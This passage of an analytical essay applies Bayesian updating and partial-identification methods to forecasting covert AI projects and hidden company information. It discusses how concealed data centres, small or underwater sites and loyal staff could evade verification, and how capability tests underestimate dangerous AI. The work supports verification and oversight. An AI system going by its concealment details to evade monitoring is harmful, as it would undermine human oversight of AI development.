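Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance that a certain country has a covert AI project, and that searchers would have a 70% chance of finding it. Assume for now that they never mistake something else for a project. Out of 1,000 such cases, 100 contain a project, and the searchers find 70 and miss 30. They also find nothing in the 900 cases without a project, so 930 searches find nothing. A project exists in 30 of those 930 cases, so her probability should fall to 3.2% when a search finds nothing. If the searchers had only a 20% chance of finding a project, they would miss 80 of the 100, and her probability would fall only to 80/980, or 8.2%.

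In general, if p is the probability before the search and d is the chance of detecting a project that exists, then

P(project given no detection) = p(1 − d) / (1 − pd).

People who agree on how likely a search was to detect a hidden project can still disagree about whether one exists after the search finds nothing, because they started with different estimates. Someone who initially put the probability of a hidden project at 50% would lower it to 23% after the search with the 70% chance of detection found nothing.

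The hardest part is estimating d, the chance of detecting a project that exists. If the forecaster starts with a 10% probability that the project exists and can't decide whether d is 70% or 20%, she can use the average of 45%, and finding nothing then lowers her probability to 5.8%. She also has to account for every step needed for a discovery to reach her. If analysts have a 70% chance of finding the project but their government would announce it only 40% of the time, she has a 28% chance of hearing about it, and hearing nothing lowers her probability to 7.4%.

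False alarms have little direct effect on the probability that a project exists after a search finds nothing. If searchers would wrongly report a project in 10% of the cases where none exists, that probability is 3.6% instead of 3.2%. The indirect effect may be worse, because investigators who have chased many false leads are more likely to dismiss a real one, which lowers d.

### Methods that fail together

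Searchers usually combine several methods, and this helps more when the methods fail for different reasons. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a hidden project exists, and searchers use four methods, each with a 50% chance of finding it if it does. If the methods are independent, all four would miss an existing project one time in 16, so finding nothing lowers the 10% to 0.7%. If whatever defeats one method defeats them all, four are no better than one, and finding nothing lowers it only to 5.3%.

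Real methods are probably somewhere in between, and small projects are an obvious shared weakness. Suppose half of the possible projects are large and half are small, and each method catches 90% of the large ones and 10% of the small ones. Each method still catches half of all projects. But all four miss a small project 66% of the time, so the final probability that a hidden project exists is 3.5%, nearly all of it from small projects. Two more methods of the same kind would lower it only to 2.9%.

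*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six "largely independent" ways for states to check each other's compliance. Three use hardware: security features built into AI chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that record measurements such as power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence work. Exceptionally loyal staff could weaken all three of these at once, though intelligence agencies can also use intercepted communications. The hardware methods don't share that weakness, but they still need much more research, and many of the devices have not been built or stress-tested.

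### Detectability by size

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) gives the most specific public estimates of what searchers could find. It concludes that searchers can mostly detect facilities down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody is trying to hide them, and that detection gets much harder below that size.

The main clue to a hidden site is its cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and gets rid of the heat through cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which look out of place on a building of only about 2,000 square metres. At 1,000 H100-equivalents, the cooling equipment looks like that of a hospital or hotel. At 100, nothing about the site's outward appearance is distinctive.

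Electricity records, like satellite images, fail to reveal small projects. A steady 10 MW load is unusual, although cryptocurrency miners and some factories also have one, but millions of ordinary commercial customers each have a load similar to 100 kW.

Deliberate concealment makes a large difference. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think a site at the top of that range would be difficult to hide. Their rough upper limit for a hidden cluster comes from the number of chips that nobody has traced to an owner, which is on the order of a million. They say the effects of concealment are very uncertain and need more study.

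A forecaster should therefore update separately for each project size. The prior probabilities and detection rates below are invented, but they follow the same general pattern.

| Size of project (H100-equivalents) | Before the search | Chance of detection | After finding nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 100,000 | 2% | 90% | 0.2% |
| 10,000 to 100,000 | 3% | 50% | 1.6% |
| Under 10,000 | 5% | 10% | 4.7% |
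| Any size | 10% | 38% | 6.4% |

The failed search lowers the overall probability of a hidden project by about a third, but that of a very large project by nine-tenths. It should reassure someone worried about a secret rival to the leading companies much more than someone worried about any covert work at all.

These size limits will shift as chips improve. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) cites an estimate that chips' performance per watt grows about 1.6-fold a year. After two years at that rate, a site with the computing power of 10,000 H100s would need about 4 MW instead of 10. A search that detects only sites of 10 MW or more would then miss a project it would have found two years earlier.

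### A perfect record on a few sites

The figure of 10,000 H100-equivalents is based on a single piece of open research, Joshua Clymer's *Data Center Classifier* (2025), on recognising data centres in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the classifier recognised every facility above 10 MW and missed every one below. The four it missed were 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. The sample therefore contained nothing between 3.2 and 10 MW, so 10 MW is a round number rather than a measured limit.

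Koopmanschap and Barten report a 100% success rate but not the number of sites tested, which strongly affects how much the result shows. If the classifier's true detection rate is d, its chance of a perfect record on n sites is dⁿ. With ten sites, a classifier that catches only 74% of data centres would still get a perfect record 5% of the time, so ten successes out of ten can't rule out a rate that low by the usual 95% standard.

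| Sites, all recognised | Lowest detection rate not ruled out | What a failed search then leaves of a 10% prior |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 55% | 4.8% |
| 10 | 74% | 2.8% |
| 20 | 86% | 1.5% |
| 100 | 97% | 0.3% |

Taken literally, a 100% detection rate would mean that a failed search reduces the probability of a hidden project to zero, which no sample of this kind could justify. The misses are also weak evidence, because missing all four small sites is compatible, by the same standard, with a detection rate of up to 53%.

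Even with a larger sample, the classifier's success rate might not apply to facilities that nobody has found. The test sites were presumably data centres that somebody had already located, and most owners of such sites have no reason to hide them.

Recognising a data centre in an image is also easier than finding one in a whole country. The research organisation Epoch AI maps large data centres from public records and satellite images. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch's warning that some sites are too obscure to appear in news, rumours or existing databases. Epoch expects to miss many below 100 MW, ten times the size at which the classifier did well. If searchers examine images of 60% of the relevant sites and recognise 95% of the data centres in them, they detect 57% overall, and a failed search lowers the probability of a hidden project from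 10% to 4.6%.

### Searching during construction or afterwards

In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) studied whether a state could carry out a training run with 100,000 H100-equivalents on the seabed. They think power and cooling would be manageable, but maintenance would be a severe obstacle. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on about 16,000 chips, unexpected faults interrupted the run roughly once every three hours. If faults grow in proportion to the number of chips, a run on 100,000 would stop about every half hour, and technicians couldn't easily reach the hardware to fix it.

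Satellites that measure heat would probably miss a working underwater site. Underwater microphones would have to be fairly close to pick it up, and even then its sound would be hard to distinguish from that of other electrical equipment. Construction is much easier to detect because it relies on a small number of ships and shipyards. Only about 60 ships worldwide can lay submarine cables, fewer can lay the power cables the site would need, and relatively few shipyards can build its pressure vessels. A forecaster can therefore learn much more from a failed search if the searchers watched those ships and yards during construction than if they started looking once the site was running. Maintenance would give searchers further chances to detect the site.

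Teague and colleagues consider underwater data centres comparatively unlikely because land-based ones would be easier to run. This affects the prior, p, while the difficulty of seeing a finished site affects d. A forecaster who learns that underwater sites are hard to detect should mostly conclude that failed searches are weak evidence about whether such sites exist, rather than raise her estimate of covert projects.

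### Leaks and whistleblowers

People can reveal a project that satellites miss. The best-known attempt to calculate how long a secret lasts is *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (2016) by the physicist David Robert Grimes. If N people know a secret and each has a probability p of exposing it in a given year, deliberately or by accident, his model gives the chance of exposure within t years as

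L(t) = 1 − exp(−t[1 − (1 − p)ᴺ]).

The part in square brackets is the chance that at least one person exposes the secret in a year. Grimes estimated p from three secrets that came out: the mass surveillance revealed by Edward Snowden, the Tuskegee study in which US health officials left Black men's syphilis untreated, and flawed forensic work at the FBI. His estimates ranged from about 4 in a million per person per year to about 250 in a million. He calculated from the lowest estimate that a faked Moon landing known to 411,000 people would have had a 95% chance of exposure within 3.7 years.

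Applying this model to AI projects has several problems. All three of his secrets leaked, and leaving out secrets that nobody has exposed makes leaks look more common than they are. His generous estimates of how many people knew each secret have the opposite effect. The model also assumes that people leak independently, but a sponsor who selects loyal staff lowers everyone's chance of leaking at once.

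The formula itself gives wrong results in some cases. Because the part in brackets can't exceed 1, a secret known to everyone on Earth would still take three years to reach a 95% chance of exposure. If the number of people who know falls over time, the calculated chance that the secret has already come out can also fall, even though the true chance can't.

The answer also varies widely with p. For a covert project with 1,000 staff over three years, the lowest rate gives a 1% chance of exposure and the highest gives 48%. Three years without a leak would therefore reduce a 10% prior that such a project exists to 9.9% at the lowest rate or 5.5% at the highest. The lack of leaks is weak evidence against a project of that size unless the forecaster has good reason to prefer the higher rate.

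Large projects should be easier to expose. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* describes people as the leakiest part of any secure project, and notes that the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed nearly 129,000 at its peak. With that many people for three years, even Grimes's lowest rate gives a 71% chance of exposure. Yet *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* recounts that the US government kept the project from the general public until it used the bomb, and published the official account five days later. This one case doesn't refute the model, especially since many of the workers didn't know what they were building. But Soviet intelligence learned about the bomb from spies such as the physicist Klaus Fuchs. A project can therefore leak to a rival government without leaking to the public, and a forecaster relying on public information would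 see no sign of it.

A leak also needs someone who will act on it. Peter Buxtun, who worked for the US Public Health Service, objected to the Tuskegee study internally in 1966, but newspapers didn't report on the study until 1972. Formal whistleblower programmes could shorten such delays. Baker and colleagues consider them relatively simple and ready to use, but are unsure how effective they would be, because that depends heavily on how many people are involved and how loyal they are.

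Human sources may become more valuable as other evidence gets noisier. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, argues that AI will make technical intelligence cheap but also produce vast amounts of disinformation. Anyone searching by technical means would then find more false leads.

### Tests that find no dangerous capability

A similar problem arises when testers examine a known AI system and find no dangerous capability. In *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) built a theoretical model of how far such tests underestimate what a system can do. They assume that testers can rank dangerous capabilities on a single scale and that a system never passes a test above its true level, so the highest level it demonstrates is a lower bound on its true level.

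How close that bound comes depends on the *test sensitivity*, r, which reflects how well the tests cover each level of danger. If r is the same at every level and the system's true level is y, the chance that the tests show nothing above some lower level x is

e^(−r(y − x)),

and on average they underestimate the true level by (1 − e^(−ry))/r.

Suppose a system's true level is 10 and regulators want to know whether it exceeds 8. With r at 0.5, the tests underestimate the level by about 2 points on average and have a 63% chance of showing that it exceeds 8. With r at 0.1, they underestimate it by 6.3 points on average, and the chance drops to 18%. If a forecaster had thought there was a 10% chance that the system was at level 10 and a 90% chance that it was below 8, a test result below 8 would lower that 10% to 3.9% in the first case and 8.3% in the second.

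The underestimate can also grow as AI improves. Suppose r is 0.5 up to level 6, and nobody has built tests for anything higher. The tests would underestimate a system at level 6 by about 1.9 points and one at level 10 by about 5.9 points. Both systems would get the same results on average, and neither could trigger a warning at level 8. A report that testers found no capability above level 8 would therefore be no evidence that none existed, because the tests could not have detected it.

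Bova and colleagues recommend that testers split their effort between tests close to the current estimated frontier and tests for more severe dangers, which limits how late they discover that a system has crossed a threshold. They acknowledge that test sensitivity will usually be hard to measure accurately. Their model also leaves out false positives, where a test exaggerates a danger.

### When finding nothing suggests good concealment

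People sometimes argue that the lack of evidence for a hidden project shows how well hidden it is. In February 1942, Earl Warren, then California's attorney general, told a congressional committee that the absence of sabotage by Japanese Americans was ominous because it suggested they were waiting for a coordinated attack. His reasoning had the same flaw as that of Spee's judges.

When a search finds nothing, a hidden project becomes less likely to exist, but any project that does exist is more likely to be well hidden. Suppose a forecaster gives a 5% chance to a well-hidden project, which searchers would find 10% of the time, and a 5% chance to a poorly hidden one, which they would find 90% of the time. After a failed search, the well-hidden project has a probability of 4.7% and the poorly hidden one 0.5%. The chance that there is any project has fallen from 10% to 5.3%, while the chance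 that it is well hidden, if it exists, has risen from 50% to 90%.

A search that finds nothing can slightly raise the probability of a well-hidden project. If searchers had no chance of finding such a project, its probability would rise from 5% to 5.2%, because the search mostly rules out a poorly hidden one. The total probability of a hidden project would still fall, to 5.8%.

Silence can raise the probability of a hidden project if researchers would normally be publishing. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British journals had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he warned Stalin that the Allies were probably working on a bomb. Suppose a country's leading AI researchers all stop publishing, which would happen 40% of the time if there were a covert project and 5% of the time if there weren't. The likelihood ratio is 8, which raises a 10% prior to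 47%. Flyorov's reasoning worked because scientists with no secret to keep usually go on publishing. Finding no evidence of a covert data centre doesn't raise the probability of one in the same way, because a country without one doesn't usually produce such evidence either.

A forecaster may also learn that a search was worse than she thought, perhaps because clouds covered the area or investigators dismissed a real lead. Her probability should then rise back towards 10%, but not above it. If she doesn't know how good the search was, and false alarms aren't a concern, she can still say the probability is between zero and 10%.

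## Setting bounds when an input is not observed

A forecaster who can say only that the probability of a hidden project is between zero and 10% has still ruled out higher probabilities. Her estimate is a simple case of *partial identification*, which means deriving the range of answers compatible with the data and stated assumptions. The economist Charles Manski began developing the approach in the late 1980s, and its standard example is a survey that some people don't answer.

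### Worst-case bounds for a survey

Suppose a pollster asks 1,000 randomly chosen AI researchers whether their employer has a model it hasn't announced. Of the 800 who answer, 480 say yes. Sampling error aside, the true share is between 48%, if the other 200 would all have said no, and 68%, if they would all have said yes. The range is 20 points wide because 20% of the sample didn't answer.

Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, derives the general result from the law of total probability:

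P(yes) = P(yes given an answer) × P(answer) + P(yes given no answer) × P(no answer).

The survey gives every term on the right except the share of non-respondents who would have said yes, which could be anything from 0 to 1. Setting it to 0 gives the lower bound and setting it to 1 gives the upper bound, so the distance between them is P(no answer), the share of people who did not answer. These are *worst-case bounds*, the range that results when the unobserved part can take any possible value. The review *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) explains that they have this name because, without assumptions, they must include every value consistent with the observed data.

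Asking more people doesn't narrow the range. If the pollster contacted 100,000 researchers and a fifth of them still didn't answer, the sampling error would almost vanish but the range would stay 20 points wide.

For an average, the width of the range also depends on the scale. If people give ratings from 1 to M, the range for the average rating is (M − 1) times the missing share, according to *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (2026). If a fifth of the scores are missing on a test marked from 0 to 100, the range for the average is 20 points wide. The average of a quantity with no upper limit, such as a time horizon, has no worst-case upper bound, though the median may have one. Suppose seven models have time horizons of 1, 2, 3, 5, 6, 8 and 12 hours, and two more have no published value. The average for all nine could be anything above 4.1 hours.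 The median must be between 3 hours, if both missing values are low, and 6 hours, if both are high.

Worst-case bounds can be almost useless when most of the data are missing. In the summer of 2024, a New York Times/Siena College poll on the US presidential election got responses from 1,532 registered voters after calling more than 113,000. Among those who chose Joe Biden or Donald Trump, 54.4% chose Trump, with a conventional margin of error of 2.5 points. In *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error*, Dominitz and Manski (2024) recalculated the result without assuming anything about the 98.6% who didn't respond, and got 50.1%, plus or minus 49.3 points.

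Pollsters usually try to correct for non-response by giving more weight to groups that answered less often. Dominitz and Manski point out that this weighting doesn't narrow the worst-case range, because the non-respondents within each group could still hold any view.

### From missing answers to hidden states of the world

The same arithmetic works for a forecast. Let E be an event, such as the arrival by 2028 of an AI system that can replace a company's researchers. Let q be the probability of some unseen state of the world, such as a covert project or an unpublished breakthrough. If the forecaster would give E a probability of a when the hidden state is absent, and b when it is present, then

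P(E) = (1 − q)a + qb.

The public evidence helps her estimate a but may be of little use for estimating b. Suppose a is 30% and she thinks q is at most 20%. P(E) could then be as low as 0.8 × 30% = 24%, if b is zero, or as high as 24% + 20% = 44%, if b is 100%. The width of this range, 20 points, equals the largest value of q she allows, so the hidden state plays the same role as the people who didn't answer the survey.

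A search that finds nothing narrows this range by lowering q. In the earlier example of searches for projects of different sizes, a failed search reduced the probability of any hidden project from 10% to 6.4%. If a is 30%, the range for E would shrink from 27–37% to 28–34%.

A pollster can count the people who didn't answer, but the forecaster has to judge q, so the range is only as trustworthy as the limit she puts on q. She must also be sure that her 30% is a, the forecast for a world without the hidden state. If the 30% already includes an allowance for secret work, putting it into the formula would count that work twice.

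Forecasters often face several hidden inputs at once. Suppose there is a 15% chance that a company has an unpublished breakthrough, a 10% chance of a covert government project, and an 8% chance that a country has far more chips than outsiders think. The chance that at least one is true is 15% if the two less likely possibilities occur only alongside the most likely one, 33% if no two ever occur together, and 30% if the three are independent. The limits of 15% and 33% hold however the possibilities are related. The logician George Boole suggested limits of this kind in the 1850s. With a at 30%, the worst-case upper bound on E is therefore between 40.5% and 53%, depending on how much the hidden inputs overlap.

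### Tipping points

A forecaster may care less about the whole range than about whether a particular conclusion survives. A *tipping point* is the smallest departure from an assumption that would overturn a conclusion. Suppose she has concluded that E is less likely than not, on the assumption that there is no hidden state. The probability reaches a threshold t when

q = (t − a) / (b − a).

With a at 30%, t at 50% and b at its maximum of 100%, this gives 0.2/0.7, or about 29%. If she is confident that q is below 29%, her conclusion holds even if the hidden state would make E certain. If the hidden state would make E less than certain, q would have to be higher to change her conclusion.

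| Probability of E if the hidden state is present (b) | Value of q at which P(E) reaches 50% |
|---|---|
| 100% | 29% |
| 80% | 40% |
| 60% | 67% |
| Below 50% | Never |

Once the tipping point is known, the forecaster still has to judge whether q is above 29%, but that is often easier than estimating q itself. Some conclusions tip at a much lower q than others. If she had said that E had at least a 25% chance, a hidden state that made E impossible would overturn her claim once q passed 17%. Forecasts already close to a threshold are also fragile. With a at 45%, a q of just over 9% could push P(E) past 50%.

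### Restricting the direction of the effect

The lower bound of 24% requires that hidden work would prevent E, which is hard to believe if E is the event that somebody has built a certain system. If hidden work can only make E happen sooner, b is at least as large as a, and the range becomes 30% to 44%. This is a *monotonicity* restriction, which fixes the direction of an effect but not its size.

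The restriction's plausibility depends on how the event is worded. An additional secret project can't stop somebody else's system from existing, but it could delay that system's public release by taking chips and staff from companies, or by alarming governments into restricting everyone once it was discovered. A forecaster predicting a public release should therefore be slower to rule out the range below 30%.

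A forecaster can also assume monotonicity across groups they can observe, such as models of different sizes. Suppose that, because some scores are missing, the forecaster knows only that small models pass a test between 20% and 40% of the time, and medium-sized ones between 10% and 60%. If pass rates don't fall as models get larger, medium-sized models must pass at least 20% of the time. Nicoletti, Peracchi and Foliano (2011) used a restriction of this type, along with a limit on how many people the survey data misclassified, to bound poverty rates in ten European countries. The assumption that larger models do at least as well may fail for particular tests, since a small model trained specifically for programming can beat a larger general one at it.

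### Shifting the missing values

Analysts can also assume a limit on how far the missing values differ from the observed ones. For the Times poll, Dominitz and Manski assumed that non-respondents were between zero and 10 percentage points less likely than respondents to prefer Trump, because supporters of the trailing candidate may be less willing to answer surveys. This changed the estimate of Trump's support to 49.5%, plus or minus 5.1 points. A looser assumption, that between 30% and 70% of non-respondents preferred Trump, gave 50.1%, plus or minus 19.7 points.

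The calculation also shows that Trump's lead would disappear if non-respondents were 4.5 points less favourable to him than respondents. A reader who thinks a gap of that size is quite possible can conclude little from the poll, whatever its official margin of error.

For a forecast, let the shift be δ, so that b = a + δ. The mixture formula simplifies to

P(E) = a + qδ.

If q is 20% and hidden work would add 30 points (δ) to the probability of E, the forecast rises from 30% to 36%. The result depends on δ, and we can't tell from the public evidence which δ is right. But the method gives people a specific number to argue about. Someone who thinks hidden work would add 50 points can use that value and get 40%.

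### Harmless gaps and overlapping ranges

Analysts don't have to assume the worst case for a missing value if they know it is missing for reasons unrelated to the value itself. *Using Missing Types to Improve Partial Identification* (2016) applies this idea to HIV testing in Malawi, where some results were missing because of careless data collection or because people had moved. Treating those gaps as unrelated to HIV status gave narrower bounds.

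Suppose testers have results for 40 of 50 AI models, and 10 of the 40 passed a dangerous-capability test. With no assumptions about the other ten, the share of all 50 that would pass is between 20% (10/50) and 40% (20/50). If six of the ten went untested only because the laboratory had no free staff that week, the testers can drop those six and work with the remaining 44. The range then narrows to between 23% (10/44) and 32% (14/44). This is justified only if the reason the six went untested is unrelated to whether they would pass. A short-staffed laboratory may put off the models that look least interesting, in which case dropping them could make the range misleading.

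Combining ranges from different sources can also give a narrower range. Manski gives the example of three clinicians whose patients' survival probabilities are known only to lie within 40–70%, 20–60% and 50–100%, because information is missing. If the true probability is the same for all three groups, it must lie in all three ranges, and so between 50% and 60%. The 40–70% range is the narrowest but doesn't affect this result, because the other two already limit the probability to 50–60%.

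A forecaster can narrow the possible range of a company's computing power by estimating one range from its electricity use and another from its purchases, then taking the overlap. She has to be sure that both ranges describe the same quantity. If one covers only chips the company owns and the other includes chips it rents, the overlap may be narrow and wrong. If the ranges don't overlap, at least one of her assumptions is false.

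### Heckman's selection correction

In the 1970s, the economist James Heckman developed a method that gives a single estimate instead of a range. He was studying wages, which economists observe only for people who have jobs, and those people may differ from everyone else in ways the data don't show. The method uses one equation for the outcome and another for whether the outcome is observed. It assumes that the unexplained parts of the two equations follow a joint normal distribution, the two-variable version of the bell curve, with some correlation ρ.

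Suppose companies publish some test scores and withhold others, and a company's willingness to publish has a correlation of ρ with the model's score. If μ is the true average score and σ the spread of the scores (their standard deviation), the average published score will be

μ + ρσλ,

where λ depends only on the share of results that companies publish. It is about 0.80 if they publish half of their results and 0.20 if they publish 90%.

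To separate μ from the selection effect, the analyst needs something that changes the chance of publication without affecting the scores. Suppose companies subject to a disclosure law publish 90% of their results, with an average of 67, while other companies publish half, with an average of 70. λ is about 0.20 for the first group and 0.80 for the second. If the underlying scores are the same in both groups, the 3-point gap must come from this difference in λ, so ρσ is about 3 / 0.6, or 5. The true average is then 67 − (5 × 0.20), or 66.

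The analyst can't verify either assumption behind this number from published scores. If the law applies only to the largest companies, which have better models, part of the gap between the groups is due to model quality rather than selection. And if the withheld scores don't follow the normal curve, perhaps because companies withhold only a few exceptional results, the correction can be very wrong.

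Without assuming a normal curve, we can only put bounds on the true average. The companies under the law publish 90% of their results, and these average 67, so on a test marked from 0 to 100 their true average is between 60.3 and 70.3. The other companies' range, 35 to 85, doesn't narrow this. Heckman's method reduces the 10-point range to a single estimate of 66, and all of that extra precision comes from assuming a normal curve for scores that nobody has published.

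### Rosenbaum's sensitivity parameter

Sometimes an analyst has all the outcomes she needs, but an unobserved cause may explain them. The statistician Paul Rosenbaum devised a way to calculate how strong such a cause would have to be to do so.

Suppose she wants to know whether AI agents help research teams finish projects on time. She pairs teams of the same size in the same field, one with agents and one without. In 20 pairs, only one team finishes on time, and in 16 of those it is the team with agents. If agents made no difference and chance had decided which team got them, 16 or more of the 20 pairs would favour the agents only about 0.6% of the time. But managers may have given agents to their most talented teams, and she has no measure of talent.

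Rosenbaum's parameter, Γ, is the largest factor by which an unobserved trait could multiply one team's odds of getting agents compared with its match. If Γ is 1, both teams in a pair are equally likely to get agents. If Γ is 1.5, then among pairs where only one team finishes on time, that team could be the one with agents in up to 1.5/2.5, or 60%, of pairs even if agents have no effect.

| Γ | Highest chance of a result this favourable if agents make no difference |
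|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6% |
| 1.5 | 5.1% |
| 2 | 15% |

By the usual 5% standard, the tipping point is just under 1.5, so a fairly modest tendency to favour talented teams could explain the whole result. Rosenbaum's best-known example is much more robust. It comes from a large American study from the 1960s that paired heavy smokers with similar non-smokers. There were 122 pairs in which exactly one person died of lung cancer, and in 110 of them it was the smoker. An unobserved trait would have to multiply the odds of smoking more than fivefold to explain this difference.

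The method doesn't estimate how large the hidden bias is, but an analyst can compare Γ with the effects of traits she measured. If a team's budget raised its odds of getting agents only 1.2-fold, a hidden factor of 5 would be surprising but a factor of 1.5 wouldn't, so in the agents example she should wait for better evidence. The same caution applies to companies' own accounts of how much AI speeds up their research when staff choose which tasks to give the AI.

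### Estimating how many cases nobody has found

If two groups search for the same hidden things, the overlap between their lists can show how many both missed. Biologists use this method, *capture–recapture*, to count fish. They catch some, mark them, put them back, and see how many fish in the next catch are marked.

Suppose journalists have a list of 40 undeclared data centres and satellite analysts have a list of 30, with 12 on both. The analysts found 12 of the journalists' 40, or 30%. If they found the same share of all undeclared data centres, then their 30 are 30% of the total, which must be 100. In general, with lists of n₁ and n₂ and an overlap of m, the estimate is

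N = n₁ × n₂ / m.

The lists contain 58 different sites between them, so the estimate implies that another 42 remain undiscovered. The estimate is sensitive to small changes in the overlap. With 8 shared sites instead of 12, the estimated total would be 150, and with 16 it would be 75.

The method assumes that the set of sites doesn't change between searches, that the searchers can tell when two entries refer to the same site, and that being on one list doesn't make a site more or less likely to be on the other. The last assumption is the hardest to defend for things that people hide. Suppose there are 200 sites, 100 conspicuous and 100 obscure. Each search finds 60% of the conspicuous sites and 10% of the obscure ones, so each list has 70 sites. The overlap is 36 conspicuous sites and 1 obscure one. The formula gives 70 × 70/37, or about 132, which is about a third too low.

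This happens because lists that catch the same cases overlap more than independent lists would, which makes the searches look more thorough than they are. The estimate is too high if the lists avoid each other's cases, for example because journalists don't write about sites that analysts have already published. For most covert activity, the first problem seems more likely, since large or carelessly hidden sites are easier for everyone to find. In that case, the estimate is best read as a rough minimum. Estimates of chip smuggling that draw on two sources, such as Epoch AI's, need similar care.

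A third list lets analysts test for some kinds of dependence between the lists and adjust for them. More lists cannot account for sites that none of the searches could have found. If there were another 100 undetectable data centres, the lists and their overlaps would be the same. Without any assumption about how the lists relate, the two original lists show only that there are at least 58 sites, and set no upper limit.

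### Sets of probabilities

A forecaster who can't choose between several probabilities can keep all of them. She starts with a set of reasonable priors, updates each one on the evidence, and reports the highest and lowest results. Suppose she thinks the chance of a hidden project is between 5% and 50%. If a search that had a 70% chance of detecting such a project, if it existed, finds nothing, the range falls to between 1.6% and 23%.

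In the earlier four-test example, the forecaster got 19% under the strong publicity rule, 80% under strong concealment and 26% when she gave the two equal weight. If she has no basis for choosing weights, she can use a set of probabilities, which ranges from 19% to 80%. That range doesn't reflect how much better one of the rules fits what the company published.

A more serious problem with very wide sets is that they can keep the forecaster from learning. If she allows every prior from zero to 100% for a hidden project, the range is still zero to 100% after a hundred failed searches, unless one of them was infallible. To learn from fallible searches, she has to exclude the extremes from the start. Sets of probabilities therefore still need assumptions, though weaker ones than a single prior does.

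### The dispute over wide ranges

The complaint that worst-case bounds are too wide to use is older than Manski's work. In a 1954 review of Alfred Kinsey's report on male sexual behaviour, the statisticians William Cochran, Frederick Mosteller and John Tukey suggested calculating the largest error that non-response could cause. Cochran later played down the idea because the values it produced were too large to be useful.

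The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) calls worst-case bounds on the effect of a treatment "often uninteresting" in practice because they often include zero. Suppose half of a company's teams have AI agents and 70% of those finish on time, compared with 50% of the rest. The share finishing on time could be anywhere from 35% to 85% if every team had agents, and from 25% to 75% if none did. The effect of agents is therefore between −40 and +60 percentage points. For any yes-or-no outcome, this range is 100 points wide and includes zero, so without further assumptions the data can never show whether a treatment helps or harms.

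Past errors are also usually much smaller than the worst case. *survey statistics total margin of error ii* (2026), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, discusses a study that found the total error of election polls from 1998 to 2014 was about twice what their reported margins implied. For the Times poll, that would mean a typical error of about 2.6 points, compared with a worst case of 49.3 on the same scale. Critics can reasonably say that ignoring this record throws away good evidence.

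The record may not carry over to other kinds of data, as the post acknowledges. When a large sample isn't random, the true error can be many times the reported one. Gelman (2014), in *buggy whip update*, also questioned whether even a random sample has any "grounding in theory" once 90% of people don't respond. More importantly, AI forecasters have no record comparable to election results, which eventually show how wrong the polls were, so they can't calculate a typical error for their estimates of secret work.

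Bayesians object for a different reason: they would put a probability distribution on the unknown quantity and average over it. In the mixture formula, suppose the forecaster's average value for q is 10% and her average for b is 60%. If q and b are independent, her forecast is 0.9 × 30% + 0.1 × 60%, or 33%. She can then give b = 0 and b = 100% less weight than values she finds much more believable. Dominitz and Manski say they understand the appeal of this approach in some contexts, but they prefer to specify only the unknown's possible range.

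Manski's reply to both groups is what he calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility. Researchers can always get a narrower answer by assuming more, but the more they assume, the less reason anyone has to believe it. Here is what that trade looks like for the same forecast, with a at 30% and q at most 20%:

| Assumption about the hidden state | Forecast |
|---|---|
| None | 24% to 44% |
| It can't make E less likely | 30% to 44% |
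| It raises the probability of E to no more than 60% | 30% to 36% |
| On average, q is 10% and b is 60% | 33% |
| It makes no difference to E | 30% |

A forecaster who ignores hidden work altogether is making the assumption in the bottom row. Its counterpart in survey research is the assumption that data are missing at random, which Manski says is rarely credible outside ideal experiments. Horowitz and Manski (1995) argue that when some people don't respond to a survey, a single answer requires untestable assumptions about the missing data, except in special cases, while bounds do not. Dominitz and Manski apply their missing-data approach to AI in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025).

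The Bayesians are right that a forecaster usually knows something about b, and that leaving this knowledge out doesn't make the forecast more cautious. Hardly anyone believes that a covert project would make powerful AI impossible, so the 24% at the bottom of the widest range isn't a serious forecast. People who ask for a probability also generally need one, because they can't choose an action from a range without a further rule, such as minimizing the largest possible regret.

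Manski is right that more public evidence won't correct a bad guess about b. Two forecasters could agree on every public test for ten years, and so reach similar estimates of a, but still disagree about what a secret laboratory could do. If one thinks b is 40% and the other 90%, with q at 10%, they will publish forecasts of 31% and 36%. The five-point difference comes entirely from their opinions about b, even though both figures look like readings of the evidence.

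His case is somewhat weaker for AI forecasts than for polls. A poll's missing share is known, but a forecaster has to guess q, and usually a as well. Her "worst case" of 24% to 44% could be wrong at both ends if the hidden state has a 35% chance instead of 20%. She also has to list the possible states of the world, and Manski accepts that decision theory doesn't address possibilities nobody has thought of.

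For most purposes, a forecaster can publish her single probability with the range and the tipping point. In this example, she might report 33%, with a range of 30% to 44% if hidden work can only help, and add that E could be more likely than not only if she put the chance of such work above 29%. Readers who disagree with her about secret projects can then substitute their own q and b without redoing her analysis of the public evidence.

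## Information held inside AI companies

Company secrets are easier to quantify than covert projects because many company secrets come out within a year or so. Most finished models are eventually released to the public, employees talk to friends at other companies, and a few outside reviewers have worked with internal data. A forecaster can use these past cases to estimate how much she is missing now.

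### What outsiders lack

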